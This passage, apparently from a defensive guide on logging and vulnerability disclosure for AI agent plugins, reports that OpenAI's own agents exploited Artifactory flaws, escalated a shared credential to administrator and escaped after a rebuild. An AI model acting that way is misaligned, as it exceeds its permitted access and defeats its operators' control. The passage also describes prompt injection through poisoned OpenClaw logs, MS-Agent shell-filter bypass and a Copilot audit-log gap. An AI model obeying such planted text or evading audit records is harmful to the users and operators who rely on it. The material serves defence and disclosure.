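OCSF is more stable than OpenTelemetry. According to AWS, whose director of security services led OCSF's founding, new versions stay strictly compatible with old ones. The maintainers of both have begun working together to combine the two kinds of data. Until that work produces something usable, a host developer would do better to define complete log entries and convert them to either format than to record only the fields the formats define.

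### What a hash chain proves

The flaw in notes-export would let an attacker overwrite any file under Ana's account, including a log stored there. The host should therefore send each entry straight to an append-only log on another account or machine, which accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones.

A hash chain makes changes to existing log entries visible. Changing one letter of a text completely changes its hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In the invented log, `prev` holds the hash of the whole preceding entry. If an attacker empties the `changed` field of entry 42, the hash of that entry no longer matches the value in entry 43. The attacker can correct that value, but this changes the hash of entry 43, so they must also correct entry 44 and every entry after it.

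Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute all the hashes with a short program, so the hash chain is useful only if someone else holds a recent hash. If the host sends its latest hash to an independent service every minute, an attacker can rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent without being caught. If the chain matches that hash, nobody has changed, removed, inserted or reordered any earlier entry.

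A hash chain doesn't prove that the log's entries are true. A plugin that runs inside the host's process, as in OpenClaw, can give the host false values, and the chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Proving who wrote an entry requires a digital signature. The chain also can't stop someone from deleting the log, though the independent service would still hold a hash that no remaining entry matches.

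Checking a log's chain for broken links cannot reveal events that the host never recorded. Such a check would have missed the OpenClaw skill commands that skipped the pre-call hook. Dehghantanha mentions an insider who turns logging off. If the host normally writes an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, a gap will show that logging stopped. But someone has to compare the log with an independent record to notice a single missing event.

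### The Copilot audit-log gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's stored documents, sometimes summarised a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. Korman noticed this by chance on 4 July 2025 while testing a product that relies on the log, so ordinary users may well have triggered it too. He could also trigger it deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. Korman calls the resulting log empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more precisely that the audit event existed but lacked the file's name. Someone about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving a usable record.

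Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. Microsoft's published process is to reproduce a flaw and then develop a fix, but Copilot's behaviour changed on 10 July, while the report was still at the reproduction stage. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. It declined to assign a CVE identifier, first because customers did not have to do anything, and then because it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it said it had no plans to tell customers. According to an update to Korman's post, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Most of these details come from Korman alone, though heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft did not inform the affected customers or the public.

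Microsoft's first reason holds for the software, because Microsoft installed the fix itself, but not for the existing records, because fixing Copilot doesn't add file names to entries that were written without them. A company that had searched its log in June and found no access to a file needed to know that this result was unreliable. Korman concedes that withholding a CVE fits Microsoft's policy for flaws below critical, but that policy doesn't explain why Microsoft told customers nothing.

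Operators can look for gaps in audit logs by performing a known action and checking the entry it produces, which is how Korman found one. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log some administrative changes that Microsoft had documented as logged.

### Secrets and personal data

Arguments and inputs can contain passwords, customer records or whole documents. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to control access to user data separately from operational data. For production systems, it recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference on the span, but it has not yet defined a common format for the reference.

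The invented entries contain hashes, and the host keeps the texts in a separate store that few people can open. If someone is entitled to have their data deleted, the operator can delete the text without breaking the chain, which covers only the hash. However, a plain hash protects short values poorly, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because computing it requires a secret key.

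The host should also replace any password or key it recognises before it writes the entry. Hiding whole arguments may hide the attack. In Ana's case, the hostile settings were in an ordinary text argument to an export.

### Cost and retention

Log entries take little storage. With 6,000 tool calls a day and an assumed 1 kB per entry, an agent produces about 2 GB a year. Prompts are much larger. If they average 400 kB and the host stores the full prompt for every call, they total 2.4 GB a day. Most of this is earlier messages repeated in each new prompt, so the host can save nearly all of the space by storing each piece of text once under its hash.

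Monitoring systems often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. Sampling is unsuitable for an audit log, because the one call that matters would probably be discarded. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by advising that software that uploads content to outside storage should do so whether or not the span is sampled.

Attacks on agents can go undiscovered for a long time. OpenAI's agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May, 55 days before the second clean-up on 20 July, so a log kept for 30 days would have lost the earliest records by then. Keeping entries for a year and texts for 90 days is a reasonable starting point where no law or contract sets another period. Once an incident begins, the operator should suspend all automatic deletion.

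### Logs that an agent reads back

When an operator asks an agent to examine its own logs, text written by strangers may enter its context. Researchers at the security firm Eye Security noticed this while setting up OpenClaw, which helped them by reading its own debug logs. The logs contained thousands of warnings, some with text taken directly from outside connections.

GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* (2026), advisory GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm, explains that when a connection to the gateway closed before it was complete, OpenClaw versions before 2026.2.13 logged its `Origin` and `User-Agent` headers without cleaning them or limiting their length. The sender controlled both headers and did not have to log in. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that a sender could insert almost 14,800 characters this way, enough for detailed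 instructions, and that more than 10,000 OpenClaw installations appeared to be reachable from the internet.

The researchers could not get the attack to work reliably. Their agent read the planted text, warned them of a possible prompt injection and took no action. The advisory rates the flaw low, and its CVSS 3.1 values give a score of 3.1 out of 10. Eye Security notes that no CVE followed. The low rating is fair because the attack needs a user to ask for help with the logs and a model that then follows the planted text, though one agent's refusal is weak evidence that others would refuse.

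OpenClaw now shortens these headers and removes control characters so that one log record can't be made to look like two. The remaining text can still contain an instruction, since a short, plain sentence is enough. An audit log also has to preserve hostile text exactly, because it is evidence. The host can keep the original in the restricted store and put only its hash and a short, cleaned extract in the log entry.

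The advisory tells users to treat logs as untrusted input and never to run instructions from them automatically. The limit on privileges that David C endorses applies here too. An agent that searches Ana's log could have only one tool, which returns selected fields, and no shell, network access or credentials. It then could not carry out an injected instruction it found in the log.

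## Coordinated disclosure with plugin maintainers

Ana's log entries show two faults in two programs, and she can't fix either one. Coordinated disclosure means privately reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, then publishing it on an agreed date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". With agent plugins, deciding whom to tell is often harder than deciding what to do with the information.

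### Finder, vendor, coordinator and user

Two international standards cover the vendor's work: ISO/IEC 29147 covers receiving reports and publishing remedies, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair in between. The standards and the CERT guide use similar roles. The finder discovers the flaw. The vendor is whoever makes or maintains the product, even a single volunteer who gives it away. A coordinator helps the others contact each other and agree on a disclosure date. Downstream users run the product or build on it, and have to install the fix.

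With agent tools, one party can hold several of these roles. Ana is both a downstream user and the finder. The host's developer also becomes a finder if its engineers trace the faulty path check in notes-export. It is also the vendor responsible for the fault that let one misplaced write turn off approval prompts. In July 2026, OpenAI was a downstream user of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and found several flaws in it, while its own agents were the attackers.

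A host developer that reports the flaw in notes-export has a conflict of interest, because it has a reason to say little about its own settings file. It also controls the block list, so a volunteer is in a poor position to argue. The finder can reduce the problem by sending both parties the same report covering both faults, as Ana did. If they still disagree, an outside coordinator can publish both views. CERT/CC promises in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to include vendors' statements even when they contradict its own assessment.

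Some flaws have no obvious vendor. CERT/CC published a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, but could not work out whom to notify. Prompt injection raises the same difficulty. A report about an agent is more useful if it names the program that carried out the harmful action, because that program has a maintainer to notify.

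### From private report to publication

The finder first needs a private way to report the flaw, such as a security email address or a private reporting form in the plugin's repository. Many small plugins have neither, in which case the finder can open a public issue that asks for a private contact without describing the flaw.

A good report lets a stranger reproduce the fault quickly. Ana would give the host and plugin versions, say that she used the default settings, and include a short script that creates the link and calls the export without the model. She would also say which limit the write crossed, that someone has already used the flaw, who else has the report, and when she hopes to publish. She would remove any keys from the log extracts. She would attach the README as a separate file marked as hostile, because the maintainer may have an agent that reads incoming reports.

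When maintainers acknowledge a report, they confirm to the reporter that someone has read it, but they don't commit to agreeing with it. The maintainer then runs the reporter's script on the reported version and the newest one, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the plugin.

The parties then agree on an embargo, which keeps the details secret until a set date. Everyone who receives the details should know that date and who else has them. CERT/CC shares information early with people it trusts who can contribute to a solution, often including vendors whose products turn out not to be affected. The parties also agree on a release date for the fix and on credit for the reporter, who often gets no other reward. CERT/CC names the reporter unless the reporter objects.

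A project can release a fix first and leave the details of the flaw to be published later. In a case that Coopersmith (2026) relayed to a security mailing list, GitHub's Security Lab reported flaws in the file archiver 7-Zip on 21 April 2026. The project released a fix on 27 April, and the lab published the details on 22 May, which gave users 25 days to update first. A determined attacker could have learned much the same by comparing the old and new versions, so the delay mainly holds back less skilled attackers.

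### A joint release for notes-export

In the invented example, Ana's report reaches both parties at 10:30 on the day of the attack, which the table calls day 1.

| When | Host's developer | Maintainer | Who waits for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, by 14:00 | Reproduces the write, writes the protection for the settings file, blocks 1.3.1 | Acknowledges the report and reproduces the write | Nobody, since a block needs no fix |
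| Day 1, by 15:00 | Proposes a release time | Withdraws 1.3.1 and agrees to the time | Both hold back the details |
| Day 2, 12:00 | Sends a test build of 4.2.1 | Sends a test build of 1.3.2 | Each waits for the other's test |
| Day 2, 15:00 | A named engineer approves 1.3.2 | Confirms that 1.3.2 works with 4.2.1 | The maintainer waits for the approval |
| Day 2, 16:00 | Releases 4.2.1 with a short notice | Releases 1.3.2 with a short notice | The maintainer waits until 4.2.1 is available |
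| Day 16 | Publishes the full attack | Publishes the full attack | Both wait for users to update |

The maintainer waits for the host because the source code of 1.3.2 reveals the flaw. Anyone who reads the change can see that the old version followed links, and could look for other plugins with the same faulty check. On a 4.2.0 host, any of those plugins could still overwrite the settings.

The host's developer has less reason to wait, because 4.2.1 protects the settings from every plugin. If the maintainer missed the release time, the developer could release it anyway and rely on the block. If the developer were late, the maintainer should wait a day at most, because 1.3.1 can still overwrite Ana's other files on any machine that has not received the block.

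A two-day embargo is short, but it is long enough here because both fixes are small. A longer one would achieve little, since an attacker already has the method and everyone else can see where to look from the public block on 1.3.1.

### When the maintainer does not answer

MS-Agent is a ModelScope framework for building agents that use tools, including one that runs shell commands. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) explains that the function `check_safe()` compares each command with a list of forbidden patterns, and that a carefully worded command gets past it. An attacker could put such a command in a document. If the agent read the document and passed the command to the shell tool, the command would run with the privileges of the MS-Agent process.

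Itamar Yochpaz reported a flaw in MS-Agent, and CERT/CC notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-2256 on 2 March, 46 days later. ModelScope had provided neither a patch nor a statement. CERT/CC advised users to run MS-Agent only on content they trust or have checked, to sandbox it or limit its privileges, and to replace the list of forbidden patterns with a list of permitted commands.

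Publication revealed to attackers which function was weak. It also gave users precautions they could take without ModelScope's help, and users had no other way to learn that they needed them. The vulnerability database GCVE (2026) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that a demonstration of the attack exists and that attackers could automate it. In November, GCVE showed a score of about 2% from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of attacks on a flaw in the next 30 days. This forecast doesn't show whether anyone has attacked MS-Agent, but it gives no sign that publication led to widespread attacks.

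The finder of a flaw in a small plugin may not get this help. CERT/CC may turn down valid reports because the severity is low or its staff lack time, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The finder can then try the plugin's other contributors, the registry and the host's developer, who can at least warn users or block the affected version.

If a volunteer maintainer answers but has no time, the finder can send a patch and a test with the report, and the host's developer can lend an engineer. The maintainer can also withdraw the faulty version in a few minutes and fix it later. Handing the plugin to a new owner is riskier, because that person can send code to everyone who has it installed. The CERT guide says that small or new vendors often have no procedure for reports and that many go through something like the stages of grief when one arrives. An angry first reply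 is therefore a poor reason to give up on a maintainer.

### Fixed deadlines and flexible ones

CERT/CC normally discloses a vulnerability after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish earlier if attacks have begun or the threat is especially serious, and later if the fix requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. It also negotiates dates with vendors when necessary.

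Without a fixed disclosure date, a vendor has little reason to hurry a repair, because users can't complain about a flaw they don't know of. Secrecy also protects users only until someone else finds the flaw, and the original finder can't know when that will happen. A known date saves the vendor and the finder from arguing over every delay. CERT/CC adds that when no responsible route to publication exists, finders often feel they have to publish by themselves to force the vendor to act.

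A disclosure deadline set in advance doesn't account for how hard the flaw is to fix. CERT/CC considers 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. A volunteer who maintains a plugin only at weekends has perhaps 13 days to work on a fix in that period. If the deadline passes without a patch, publication tells attackers about a flaw that users can't fix.

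That last objection is weaker for plugins than for most software. Few people can stop using their operating system while they wait for a patch, but most can switch off an export plugin, so a warning is useful to them even if no fix ever arrives. The argument for flexibility is strongest when the flaw lies in something many programs share, such as the Model Context Protocol, because nobody can switch that off without losing most of their plugins.

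The finder can also treat silence and slow progress differently. The *Disclosure Policy* of the security firm RCE Security gives vendors 14 days to respond before the firm publishes. Vendors who respond with sound reasons get up to 45 days, and the firm expects an update at least every two weeks. It justifies the 14-day limit by saying that, in its experience, vendors who stay silent that long rarely answer later. For a plugin, I would soften only the first step by having the finder contact the registry and the host's developer after 14 days of silence instead of publishing. After 45 days, the public should be told that the plugin is unsafe, though the exact method of attack can stay private longer if a fix is close.

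### Attacks already under way

When attackers are already using a flaw, a long embargo mostly keeps victims uninformed. The vendor should immediately publish a way to limit the harm, even if it's only advice to switch the plugin off, and can add the explanation later.

OpenAI's agents were using the Artifactory flaws before anyone at OpenAI understood them. OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog on 6 July 2026, the day after responders found the compromised service. Agents had used that flaw on 26 June to turn a shared credential into an administrator's. CVE-2026-65616, on JFrog's list of advisories, matches that description. JFrog reserved the identifier on 22 July, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65616* (2026), and published it on 27 July, 21 days after the report.

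Agents later used other flaws, which JFrog published at different times. OpenAI confirms the CVE identifier only for the container image flaw. The CVE matches for the other two are inferred from the flaws' descriptions.

| Flaw | Agents' use of it | JFrog's publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token refresh, CVE-2026-65616 | 26 June | 27 July | 31 days |
| Container image cache, CVE-2026-66384 | From 9 July | 12 August | 34 days |
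| Ruby package handling, CVE-2026-65617 | 13 July | 27 July | 14 days |

OpenAI does not date its later reports, so the table can't show how long JFrog spent on each one. The two companies reproduced the flaws together and checked the patches. This made sense because OpenAI had records of successful attacks and JFrog knew the code.

JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* lists nine flaws fixed in version 7.161.15, released on 27 July. JFrog warned that an attacker could chain several of them into a critical attack if the customer allowed anonymous access. Fixing linked flaws together makes sense, because a patch for one can lead attackers to the next. But the fix for the container image flaw came only with 7.161.16 on 12 August, along with 20 other fixes. Self-hosted customers therefore remained exposed for another 16 days to a flaw that agents had already exploited.

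Some of the August fixes came from findings by researchers outside OpenAI. The security firm NetSPI found two of the flaws that JFrog published on 12 August. For flaws that OpenAI found, the records credit its staff. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, from the trade site it-daily, reports that at least three of the July records name OpenAI researchers, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026) lists Khai Tran of OpenAI as the finder of an August flaw.

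JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and that a vendor who leaves a flaw found by a model unfixed for weeks gives "a gift to attackers". JFrog also writes that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's timeline, in which agents escaped through another flaw within two days of the rebuild.

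Three weeks from report to publication is well within CERT/CC's 45 days, and JFrog had to fix several of the July flaws in six supported version lines. But disclosure still took "weeks", so JFrog's own standard looks more like an aim than a description of this case.

A later flaw shows how little time users may have to respond. On 28 August JFrog published CVE-2026-82329, which could let an attacker gain administrator rights without logging in. By 2 September CISA had added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). JFrog had published a workaround for customers who could not upgrade quickly, which involved changing one settings file and restarting.

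In October, JFrog released fixes for several high-severity flaws but withheld the details, including the CVE identifiers, to protect customers who had not yet upgraded. Those customers have to decide how urgent the upgrade is without knowing what it fixes. This trade-off is reasonable for a few days, but it gets worse the longer the vendor withholds the details, because attackers can study the new version in the meantime.

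### One faulty library in many plugins

Suppose the faulty path check came from a library that 50 plugins use. The library's maintainer has to fix it first, because the plugin maintainers need that fix for their own updates. But publishing the fix before the plugins have updated shows attackers the flaw while all 50 are still vulnerable.

Telling every maintainer in advance makes a leak more likely. If each of 50 maintainers has a 99% chance of keeping the secret, and their chances are independent, the chance that they all keep it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Telling only the five with the most users raises that to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a private warning should go to only a few maintainers and why the embargo should be short.

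The host's developer may be able to avoid the choice by stopping every plugin from writing outside the workspace. One release would then protect users of all 50 plugins, and the maintainers could update in their own time. The registry can search its catalogue for the library, so nobody has to rely on maintainers to recognise that they use it.

### A maintainer who may be the attacker

A private report to a malicious maintainer gives them time to delete evidence, change servers and use stolen keys. The finder should first save a copy of the plugin, then report it to the registry and the host's developer instead.

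ClawHub forwards reports about flaws in code to the publisher. On a registry that does this, reporting a plugin that deliberately steals keys as a "vulnerability" may warn the thief, so the finder should report the listing as malicious instead.

It can be hard to tell a careless flaw from a malicious one. The path check in notes-export is a common mistake, and nothing else in the plugin suggests bad intent. Code that fetches commands from an unexplained server is much harder to explain as a mistake. If the finder can't tell whether a flaw is deliberate, it is still better to contact the registry before the maintainer, because the registry can hide the plugin while it investigates and restore it if the maintainer acted in good faith.

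An honest maintainer may have lost control of their account. A message sent through it could then reach the intruder, so the finder should contact the maintainer through a channel independent of the account, such as a phone number or a colleague.

### Reports written by machines

JFrog's advisory list has eight entries from 2024, none from 2025, and 43 added between 27 July and 28 August 2026. People found some of these flaws, and the list doesn't show how many were found by AI models. But after the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to search critical infrastructure for flaws, and JFrog expects such models to find many more.

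A company with a security team can work through that many valid reports, if slowly, but a volunteer can't. Invalid reports add to the load because a model can write a convincing one in seconds, while a person may need hours to refute it. The curl project, which maintains a widely used file-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 after its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained about the burden of machine-written ones. Ending payments discourages people who submit guesses for money, but it also leaves careful researchers unpaid.

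OpenClaw requires reporters to reproduce a flaw and name the boundary it crosses. This is fairer than banning AI-written reports, since a correct report is useful whoever wrote it. A plugin maintainer could also require a script that fails on the current version, and run it in a disposable virtual machine before reading the written report. This would exclude some real flaws, especially ones that need a particular account or service to reproduce, so the maintainer needs a way to make exceptions.

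A maintainer may want an agent to do the first sorting of vulnerability reports. Like an agent that searches logs, it needs narrow permissions. It should be able to label and group reports, but not close them, run code they contain, or read private discussions of other flaws.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets reporting deadlines that apply even during an embargo. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026 and also cover products that were already on the market. They bind manufacturers, including companies that supply software commercially in the EU.

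Two kinds of event trigger the duties. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher reports but nobody has used does not qualify. The second is a severe incident that affects the product's security, such as a break-in that lets someone add malicious code to it. The 2025 attack on the Amazon Q extension would probably have counted.

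| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a corrective or mitigating measure becoming available | Within one month of the 72-hour notification |

The manufacturer sends these reports through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also has to inform affected users. The reports are not public, and in exceptional cases the national team can delay passing them to other countries' teams, for instance during a coordinated disclosure.

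A volunteer who publishes a free plugin and makes no money from it has no duty to report, because they are not a manufacturer under the Act. The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development, and must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that development. Authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act, and they can't fine micro and small enterprises for missing the 24-hour deadline.

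Suppose the host in Ana's case is a commercial product sold in the EU and the maintainer of notes-export is a volunteer. On a cautious reading, the host's developer becomes aware when her evidence arrives at 10:30 on day 1. The early warning is due by 10:30 on day 2, before either fix is out, and the notification by 10:30 on day 4. If the block on 1.3.1 counts as a mitigating measure, the final report is due on day 15. These reports concern the unprotected settings file, which is the developer's own fault, and the maintainer doesn't have to file any.

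From December 2027, Article 13 will require a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component built into its product, including an open-source one, to report the flaw to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This would cover a plugin that ships with the host, but probably not one that Ana installed herself, like notes-export.

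## Filing a CVE and publishing the advisory

In the invented example, both fixes are out by the afternoon of day 2, each with a short notice. A company that runs the host on thousands of laptops still has to find out which ones are at risk. Nobody there reads the release notes of every plugin, so the company relies on a scanner that looks up flaws by identifier, which a CVE record supplies.

### What a CVE record is for

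CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international programme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability one identifier and one public record. The programme's current rules are the *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August. A record must contain at least one affected product, the type or cause of the vulnerability, a description in English and at least one public reference other than the record itself.

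The rules don't require a CVE record to include a severity score, and an identifier should be assigned whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC, for example, published the MS-Agent record without a patch. A record also need not state whether anyone has exploited the flaw. After JFrog published several Artifactory records on 27 July 2026, The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) noted that neither JFrog nor OpenAI had said whether any of them matched the flaws the agents used. Customers could learn from the records which version to install, but not whether they should check for an intruder first.

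### Finding someone to assign it

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign CVE identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, and others are researchers, coordinators or national response teams. The CVE programme publishes a list of CNAs with their scopes and contact details. A finder checks the list for the vendor first, because the CNA with the most appropriate scope has the right of first refusal. If the vendor isn't a CNA, the finder looks for one with a wider scope or asks a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, the non-profit that also serves as the programme's secretariat.

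A vendor can't block an identifier for a public flaw by ignoring the request. If it refuses or stays silent for 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still secret and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through a dispute procedure instead. To protect finders, the August revision removes the right of first refusal from any CNA that accepts requests only under terms that hinder assigning and publishing.

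A CNA reserves an identifier by setting the number aside, often during an embargo, and publishes it by adding the record to the public list. The entry for a reserved number gives no information about the flaw. JFrog reserved CVE-2026-65616 five days before it published the record. Once a CNA discloses an identifier, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72. It must reject any number it never uses. The year in an identifier can be the year of reservation, so it doesn't reliably show the age of the flaw.

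### From a private GitHub advisory to a CVE

GitHub is itself a CNA, which makes it the usual route for a small open-source plugin. If the maintainer of notes-export keeps the code there, the process has these steps:

1. Ana submits a private report, which becomes a draft advisory. Only the maintainers and the people they invite can read it.
2. The maintainer fills in the affected versions, the weakness and the credit, and writes the fix in a private copy of the repository.
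3. The maintainer requests a CVE from within the draft. GitHub's staff check the request and reserve an identifier.
4. The maintainer publishes the advisory along with the fixed release, and GitHub publishes the CVE record.

Every published GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) has a GHSA identifier. Requesting a CVE is optional, so a maintainer who skips that step still has a public advisory with an official-looking identifier.

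### What qualifies

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" means the definition covers more than what the developer promised. For example, a host that asks for approval before risky commands implies that plugins must not change the approval settings, even if its developer never wrote that rule.

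Some of the rules bear directly on agent tools. This table applies them to cases from earlier sections.

| Case | Rule | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI trusted every folder in headless mode | A default that causes surprising or poorly documented security behaviour should count | CVE |
| A ClawHub skill that steals passwords | Code written to be malicious must not count | No CVE |
| Amazon Q extension with an attacker's code added | A product that someone has modified to be malicious may count | The CNA decides |
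| A reworded instruction that gets past an injection filter | Evading an inherently imperfect detector should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw | Usually no CVE |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot left file names out of its audit log | A CNA must not refuse only because the product is a cloud service or uses AI | CVE, marked as a hosted service |

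A CVE record carries the tag "exclusively-hosted-service" when every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. If customers can also run the product themselves, as with Artifactory, the CNA must leave the tag off, because self-hosting customers have to install an update.

Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should disclose a flaw and assign an identifier if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. Companies that relied on Copilot's audit log were in that position. But "should" marks a recommendation in the rules, so a vendor that disagrees can decline without breaking them. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign the identifier.

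### When one report becomes two records

A CNA should assign separate CVE IDs to flaws that can be fixed independently. If it isn't sure that two flaws are independent, it should assign one ID to both. Two conditions that do harm only together, such as an integer overflow and a buffer overflow that happens only after it, count as a single vulnerability.

The notes-export attack differs from that last case because each fault also does harm without the other, even though the attacker needed both to turn off Ana's approval prompts. Each fault also has its own fix from a different developer.

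A single identifier for the flaws in the host and in notes-export would leave users unsure whether they were affected. Someone who had never installed notes-export would reasonably ignore a record about it, even though their host was exposed to other plugins. A company that had updated the host could mark the identifier as resolved while the plugin still followed links.

The same reasoning applies to the earlier case of 50 plugins that share one faulty library. If the bug is in the library's code, all 50 plugins share the library's CVE ID. If the library offers a safe way to check a path and the plugins use it wrongly, each vulnerable plugin gets its own CVE ID. Updating a plugin to the corrected library never counts as a new vulnerability, and the plugin's advisory should cite the library's CVE.

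### The two records for notes-export

These records are invented, and their identifiers begin with CVE-1900, the prefix the rules reserve for examples. The weakness comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of flaw types. Here the host's developer is a CNA for its own products only, so it can't assign the plugin's identifier. The maintainer gets that one from GitHub.

| Field | Plugin record | Host record |
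|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-1900-41001 | CVE-1900-41002 |
| Assigned by | GitHub | The host's developer |
| Product | notes-export | The agent host |
| Affected | 1.3.0 and 1.3.1 | 4.0.0 to 4.2.0 |
| Fixed | 1.3.2 | 4.2.1 |
| Weakness | CWE-59, following a link without resolving it before file access | CWE-732, incorrect permissions on a critical resource |
| Description | notes-export checks that an export path lies within the workspace before it resolves symbolic links. An attacker who supplies a repository containing a crafted link can cause the plugin to write chosen text to any file that the user can modify. | The agent host allows plugins to write to the file that stores its approval settings. An attacker who can direct a plugin's writes can turn off approval prompts, after which commands run without the user's consent. |
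| References | Maintainer's advisory; release notes for 1.3.2; the host's record | Developer's advisory; release notes for 4.2.1; the plugin's record |
| Credit | Ana (finder) | Ana (finder) |

The credit has a field of its own because the rules forbid naming people, organisations or tools in the description.

Ana reported only that 1.3.1 was faulty. To fill in the affected versions, the maintainer ran her script on older releases and found that the flawed check was introduced in 1.3.0. The host's developer then extended the block to 1.3.0. If the record had listed only 1.3.1, users of 1.3.0 would have been led to believe they were safe.

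Scanners read the version range in a structured form:

```json
"affected": [{
  "vendor": "example-maintainer",
  "product": "notes-export",
  "versions": [{"version": "1.3.0", "lessThan": "1.3.2",
                "status": "affected", "versionType": "semver"}]
}]
```

A scanner that finds notes-export on a laptop checks it against this range and raises an alert if the installed version is 1.3.0 or later but earlier than 1.3.2.

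Both records appear on day 2 with the fixes, two weeks before the full account of the attack, so they reveal the type of flaw early. A CNA may omit the type only while it can't determine what the type is, so the maintainer can't ask GitHub to hold back CWE-59 until day 16. Publishing it early does little harm, because the source code of 1.3.2 already reveals it. On day 16 the two CNAs add the full account as a reference.

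### What users need beyond the record

A record identifies the flaw and the fixed version, and most users need more help than that. The advisory should state plainly that an attacker has already used both flaws, and then tell users what to do and in what order. In the invented example, both notices include these instructions:

1. Before you update, quit the host. Copy its settings file, its log and any repository you have opened since installing notes-export 1.3.0. Copy links as links.
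2. Open the settings file. If approval prompts are off and you didn't turn them off, assume that someone has attacked you.
3. Search the log for calls to notes-export that changed a file outside the workspace. If your log doesn't record file changes, finding nothing proves nothing.
4. If you find signs of an attack, use another computer to revoke every token and key that the agent could reach. Look for unfamiliar logins in those accounts. Reinstall the machine before you use the agent again.
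5. If you find no signs, install host 4.2.1 and notes-export 1.3.2. If you can't update yet, switch the plugin off and end every open session.
6. Check that approval prompts are on before you start work.

Users copy the settings file before updating because an installer may rewrite it and replace its timestamp. The final check is needed because version 4.2.1 prevents plugins from changing the settings but keeps the existing ones, so a user who only installed the update would still be running the attacker's configuration.

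### OpenClaw's 200 advisories

Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, reports that researchers turned their attention to OpenClaw early that year. Within three weeks of going viral, the project had published more than 200 GitHub advisories, many about command execution, authorisation checks, allowlists or plugin limits. VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company and CNA, counted 170 without a CVE and asked to take on all of them. It used a custom called "dibs", in which a CNA tells the others that it intends to evaluate a flaw.

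VulnCheck had already written to two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other replied that GitHub advisories were "fine at this stage, thanks". MITRE then rejected the request for dibs, saying that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability and can't mark a whole supplier as "hot".

Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought this pedantic when someone was offering to do the work. But MITRE had a reasonable point, because a CNA has to establish for each report that a vulnerability exists, and OpenClaw also publishes advisories for other purposes, such as clarifying its trust model. A bulk assignment could have given CVE IDs to flaws that didn't exist. Meanwhile, users had to wait for someone to review the advisories one at a time.

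VulnCheck did most of that work in the end. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) breaks down the 413 published CVE records that named OpenClaw on 6 May:

| CNA | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 376 | 91% |
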